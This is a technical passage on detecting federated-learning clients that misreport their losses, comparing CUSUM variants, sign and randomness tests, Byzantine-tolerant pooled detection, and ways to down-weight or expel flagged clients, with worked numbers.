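An ordinary CUSUM gives a loss the same score whether the suspected manipulation began yesterday or 50 rounds ago. If the server expects drift, the later losses should count for more. For a suspected drift of ρ per round, the log-likelihood ratio of a loss in the j-th round after the suspected start is

ρj × x − (ρj)²/2

where x is the loss's distance above the baseline, in σ. With ρ = 0.01, a loss 0.9σ above the baseline scores 0.009 if the drift began in that round and 0.325 if it is the 50th round.

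This breaks the shortcut that lets CUSUM store one number per client. Liang and colleagues show why with three observations, 1, 0 and 10, and a suspected change that grows exponentially. After two observations, the change is more likely to have started at the second than at the first, but after the third, the first is the most likely start. The server would then need data that an ordinary CUSUM has already discarded. They therefore keep a window of recent observations and recalculate the score for every possible start within it. The window must be longer than the expected delay. If the rate of drift is unknown, the server can also try a range of rates and keep the highest score. For a window of 200 losses, the extra computation is negligible compared with that of training.

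When false alarms are very rare, this method achieves the minimum delay that Liang and colleagues derived for growing changes. At realistic settings the gain is small. A threshold of log γ guarantees an ARL0 of at least γ. With γ = 100,000, the method detects a drift of 0.01σ per round without scatter after about 88 rounds, compared with 94 for the ordinary CUSUM with k = 0.5σ and 84 with k = 0.25σ. The log γ threshold is stricter than it needs to be, so the true delay could be somewhat shorter. Even so, a server that has already lowered its allowance has little reason to add this method for steady drift, though the method is more useful against changes that accelerate.

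An attacker could instead let the manipulation fade. The proof does not cover changes whose evidence per round shrinks as fast as 1/n, where n counts the manipulated rounds. For normally distributed losses, this corresponds to a shift that shrinks as 1/√n, for example 1σ in the first round, 0.5σ in the fourth and 0.1σ in the hundredth. But such an attacker adds only about 27σ in total over 200 rounds, while a client that invents its losses can add 104σ over the same 200 rounds under a CUSUM with k = 0.5σ and h = 4σ.

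### Baselines that a client cannot move

The most direct way to keep a client from moving its own baseline is to freeze its offset after the trusted rounds. But a frozen offset goes out of date when an honest client's data change, so an operator may prefer one that updates only while the client's sum is at zero. This protects the offset from jumps but not from drift. A client that always reports a loss just under k above the current baseline keeps its sum at zero, so the baseline keeps following it, as fast as if the server had no such rule. It is safer to limit how far the offset can move in total. If it can never rise more than c above its trusted value, a client that causes no alarm in n rounds can exceed that value by at most

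h + (k + c)n

in total. With k = 0.25σ, h = 6.52σ and c = 0.25σ, this is 106.5σ over 200 rounds, about what a frozen baseline permits with k = 0.5σ. Larger changes would then need an operator to ask the client what happened.

A lone attacker can barely move the median of all clients' losses, which is used to remove the falling trend. If one of 100 clients reports an enormous loss, the median rises by only about 0.013σ, however long the client keeps doing so.

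Colluding clients can shift the median more than a single client can. Suppose 20 of 100 clients drift upward together and stop at 0.5σ. The median rises by about 0.1σ, so they appear to be only 0.4σ too high, and the detection delay with k = 0.25σ and h = 6.52σ grows from 23 rounds to 31. The honest clients look 0.1σ too low, which cuts their ARL0 on the downward sum from 335 to about 150. If the server expels clients after an alarm, these extra false alarms may do more harm than the longer delay. Once half the clients collude, the server needs a reference from outside the group, such as a loss it measures itself.

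Comparing each hospital only with others of the same specialty helps honest hospitals with unusual data, but in a group of five, three colluding hospitals control the median.

### Tests of shape

A client that invents its reported losses can hold them at 0.3σ above the baseline forever without triggering a CUSUM with k = 0.5σ. Real losses, by contrast, should fall about half on each side of their median, in no particular order, and a server can test for this directly.

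In *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2020) proposed a CUSUM for vehicle sensors that ignores the size of each deviation. The sum goes up by 1 when the monitored value is above a reference point and down by 1 when it is below, but never falls below zero. It triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold τ. A second sum tracks deviations in the other direction. They apply the test to the squared residual, but a loss monitor could apply it to the residual itself, with the honest median as the reference point. If both signs are equally likely, their Markov-chain calculation gives an average of τ(τ + 1) rounds between false alarms. With τ = 18, that average is 342 rounds, and the invented plateau at 0.3σ triggers an alarm in round 18.

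The sign test loses this advantage when the losses scatter. It then needs about 70 rounds to detect a plateau of 0.3σ, compared with 60 for the CUSUM with k = 0.5σ and 46 with k = 0.25σ. It takes 26 rounds to detect a 1σ jump and at least 18 to detect any jump, however large. Bonczek and Bezzo therefore run it alongside an ordinary CUSUM, which limits the size of the manipulation.

An attacker could get past both by alternating losses 0.9σ above the baseline with losses 0.01σ below it. The signs balance and the CUSUM with k = 0.5σ never builds up, yet the average excess is about 0.45σ. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, combine two tests that would expose this series:

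- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the residuals in a window by absolute size, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. In 40 rounds of the alternating series, the negative residuals get the 20 lowest ranks, which add up to 210. The expected total is 410, with a standard deviation of 74.
- The runs test counts how often the series switches between rising and falling. Forty random values should form about 26 rising or falling runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The alternating series forms 39. A perfectly smooth upward drift forms only one, so this test can catch it long before the 78 rounds that CUSUM needs at 0.01σ per round.

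Bonczek and colleagues use the runs test because an attacker could design a pattern that passes the Wilcoxon test. The normal approximations behind the two tests need windows of at least 20 and 25 values, which rules out most phones.

The sliding-window test of Kurt and colleagues checks the whole distribution. It divides the range of normal values into intervals, counts how many recent values fall into each, and computes

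χ = Σᵢ (Nᵢ − Lpᵢ)²/(Lpᵢ)

where L is the window length, Nᵢ is the count in interval i and pᵢ is its normal probability. With 20 losses and four equally likely intervals, each should contain about five. Counts of 1, 3, 7 and 9 give χ = 8.0, which honest data would exceed a little less than 5% of the time.

With 100 honest clients, a test at the 5% level gives about five false alarms per round, which is far too many for a federation. Bonczek and colleagues monitor how often alarms occur over a longer period and declare a sensor compromised only when the rate is too high. Honest losses can also fail these tests because the Wilcoxon test assumes a symmetric distribution and all of the tests assume independent rounds. Skewed or autocorrelated losses would need thresholds set by trial.

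An attacker's best response is to make the false losses look random. The simplest way is to train honestly and add a small constant to each true loss. The runs test cannot detect this, because adding a constant does not change whether the losses rise or fall from one to the next. But the attacker then loses the smoothness that kept CUSUM from flagging the false losses. An attacker who can simulate every test could instead search for an invented series that passes them all with a somewhat higher average. Shape tests make this search harder but do not rule it out.

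### Evidence from outside the loss report

CUSUM's optimality limits what any detector can extract from one series. A second series is not subject to that limit, because its evidence adds to the first. If a manipulation shifts two independent, normally distributed measurements by a and b standard deviations, it is as detectable as a single shift of

√(a² + b²)

For example, a client that shifts its reported loss by 0.1σ takes about 243 rounds to detect at γ = 1,000. If the same manipulation also shifts a statistic of the client's updates by 0.5σ, a detector that combines the loss with that statistic needs about 30 rounds, so the attacker has to keep both shifts small to stay covert.

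When the server measures the loss, it can also draw fresh test examples every round, so the client cannot predict the measured value exactly or keep it perfectly smooth. The server can reduce the scatter too, by using more examples. If most of the scatter comes from the choice of examples, quadrupling their number halves σ. A given manipulation is then twice as large relative to σ, so a covert attacker can add at most half as much to the loss as before, with no increase in false alarms.

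If the server uses measured loss to select or weight clients, they gain nothing by exaggerating the loss they report. The server still cannot use measured loss to detect a client that trains honestly and only exaggerates its report.

Checking the updates themselves can catch an attacker who reports ordinary losses but sends a corrupted model. The rank-based CUSUM of Xie and colleagues is one way to add up this evidence over time. If the server splits its false-alarm budget equally between a loss chart and an update chart, each with k = 0.5σ, the delay at 1σ rises from about 8 rounds to 10. This is a small drawback, since the update chart can catch attacks that don't show up in reported losses. Subtle updates and backdoors may still escape both charts, and the server can't use the update chart if a privacy scheme encrypts the updates.

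### Pooling evidence from many clients

Some manipulations affect many clients at once, such as tampering with software that all the hospitals use. The shift in each client may be too small to detect on its own, but a pooled CUSUM, which adds up the scores of all clients, can detect it quickly. With 30 clients, a shift of 0.25σ in each and an ARL0 of 100,000, the continuous-time formulas give a delay of about 11 rounds.

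A single dishonest client can make the pooled test raise false alarms. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, studied sensors that report to a control centre, where one sensor may be "Byzantine", meaning it can send anything. If that sensor constantly sends values N times as high as the shift the detector is looking for, where N is the number of sensors, the pooled sum rises as fast as it would in a real attack on all of them. In the example above, a false alarm then comes after about 11 rounds instead of 100,000.

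If the centre raises its threshold until false alarms are again as rare as intended, the threshold has to grow in proportion to the desired ARL0, because a steadily rising sum reaches any threshold in a time proportional to the threshold's height. The delay in detecting a real change then also grows in proportion to ARL0, rather than with its logarithm. By the paper's formulas, this delay is at least N/(3N − 2) of ARL0, or about a third.

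Their simplest remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each sensor, ignore the first sensor that alarms, and act on the second. One dishonest sensor cannot cause an alarm alone, and it cannot prevent one by staying silent. Their faster version divides the sensors into three groups, runs a pooled CUSUM in each, and waits for two groups to alarm. Two groups would not be enough, because the dishonest sensor could silence its own group and so block any rule that needs both. The delays for 30 clients, a 0.25σ shift and an ARL0 of 100,000 are:

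| Rule | Delay (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Pooled CUSUM, everyone honest | about 11 |
| Pooled CUSUM, one dishonest client | at least 34,000 |
| Second alarm, one dishonest client | at most about 670 |
| Two of three groups, one dishonest client | at most about 64 |

The last two values are upper limits for large ARL0 and hold whatever the dishonest client does. If up to b clients may be dishonest, and b is less than half of all clients, the centre can wait for b + 1 alarms. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) extends the theory to changes that affect only an unknown subset of the sensors. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes another rule, which compares the sum of the L smallest CUSUM values with a threshold. With a suitable L, a few dishonest clients cannot force an alarm by inflating their own values.

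By design, these rules ignore a lone alarm, so they can supplement individual charts but not replace them. They also need a baseline other than the median of the current round. If every client's loss rises by 0.25σ, the median does too, and subtracting it removes the change that the pooled test should detect.

### Designing for a minimum amount of harm

Choosing how low to set the allowance resembles a problem that *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) models as a game between an attacker and a detector. In the paper's setting, a mediator recommends actions to several players, as routing software recommends roads to drivers. An attacker falsifies the recommendations to reduce one player's payoff, and that player watches its own payoffs for signs of tampering. The attacker gains what the player loses, and each false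 alarm carries a fixed penalty for the player.

Without a further condition, the attacker might prefer a vanishingly small manipulation that lasts almost forever. Kazari and colleagues therefore require an average harm of at least ε per step. For a given amount of harm, the attack that is hardest to detect reweights the honest distribution π of payoffs u:

τ_θ(u) = π(u)e^(−θu) / Σₘ π(m)e^(−θm)

Suppose the honest payoffs are 1, 2 and 3, each with probability 1/3. With θ = ln 2, the probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the average falls from 2 to about 1.57. All three payoffs still occur, so the attack can't be detected from any single observation.

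The player's best response is a generalised CUSUM. In every round, it finds the most likely starting time and the most likely θ among the values that cause at least ε of harm. It is asymptotically optimal as the penalty for a false alarm grows. In a simulated traffic network, it limited the losses effectively.

If losses are normally distributed and the attacker wants to raise them, the same reweighting shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. The constant shift that Ramtin and colleagues analysed is therefore also the hardest manipulation to detect for a given average excess. An operator could choose the smallest average excess worth preventing, say 0.25σ, and search only for shifts of at least that size. This gives a principled way to choose the allowance, but it leaves the server poorly protected against an attacker who accepts a smaller excess.

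### Expelling a client or reducing its weight

At an ARL0 of about 335, false alarms are too frequent for a server to expel clients at their first alarm. Temporary down-weighting, as in the FL-LTD defence, does less damage. The table shows a client's long-run average weight if each alarm cuts its weight to a tenth for a fixed period, after which the detector's sum restarts at zero. The detector uses k = 0.25σ and h = 6.52σ.

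| Length of penalty | Honest client | Attacker at 0.25σ | Attacker at 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 100 rounds | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

A long penalty restrains both attackers but reduces the honest clients' influence by a fifth. Shortening the penalty makes that loss small, but it then hardly restrains the patient attacker.

A server can combine the two responses by using one sum with two thresholds. It reduces a client's weight while the sum is above 6.52σ and expels the client at 17.7σ. If a client's loss jumps by 1σ, the server reduces its weight after about 9 rounds and expels it after 24. For a 0.25σ jump, these steps take 59 and 356 rounds. An honest client that crosses the lower threshold by chance usually recovers its full weight soon, because its sum tends to fall.

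Expelling clients causes another problem when they hold different data. Parsa and colleagues point out that it can leave some labels underrepresented among the remaining clients, and that equal weights do not correct this. If two of ten hospitals hold most of the examples of a rare disease, expelling one of them by mistake removes about half of what the model could learn about it. Their FedLAW method learns the weights, but it needs two exchanges with the clients per training step instead of one. They argue that the model also learns faster, so the total number of exchanges may be only slightly higher, or even lower.

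Attackers can also adapt to lower weights. A client can regain its full weight by behaving honestly during each penalty, or offset a cut to a tenth of its weight by sending an update ten times as large. The server should therefore also limit the size of updates.
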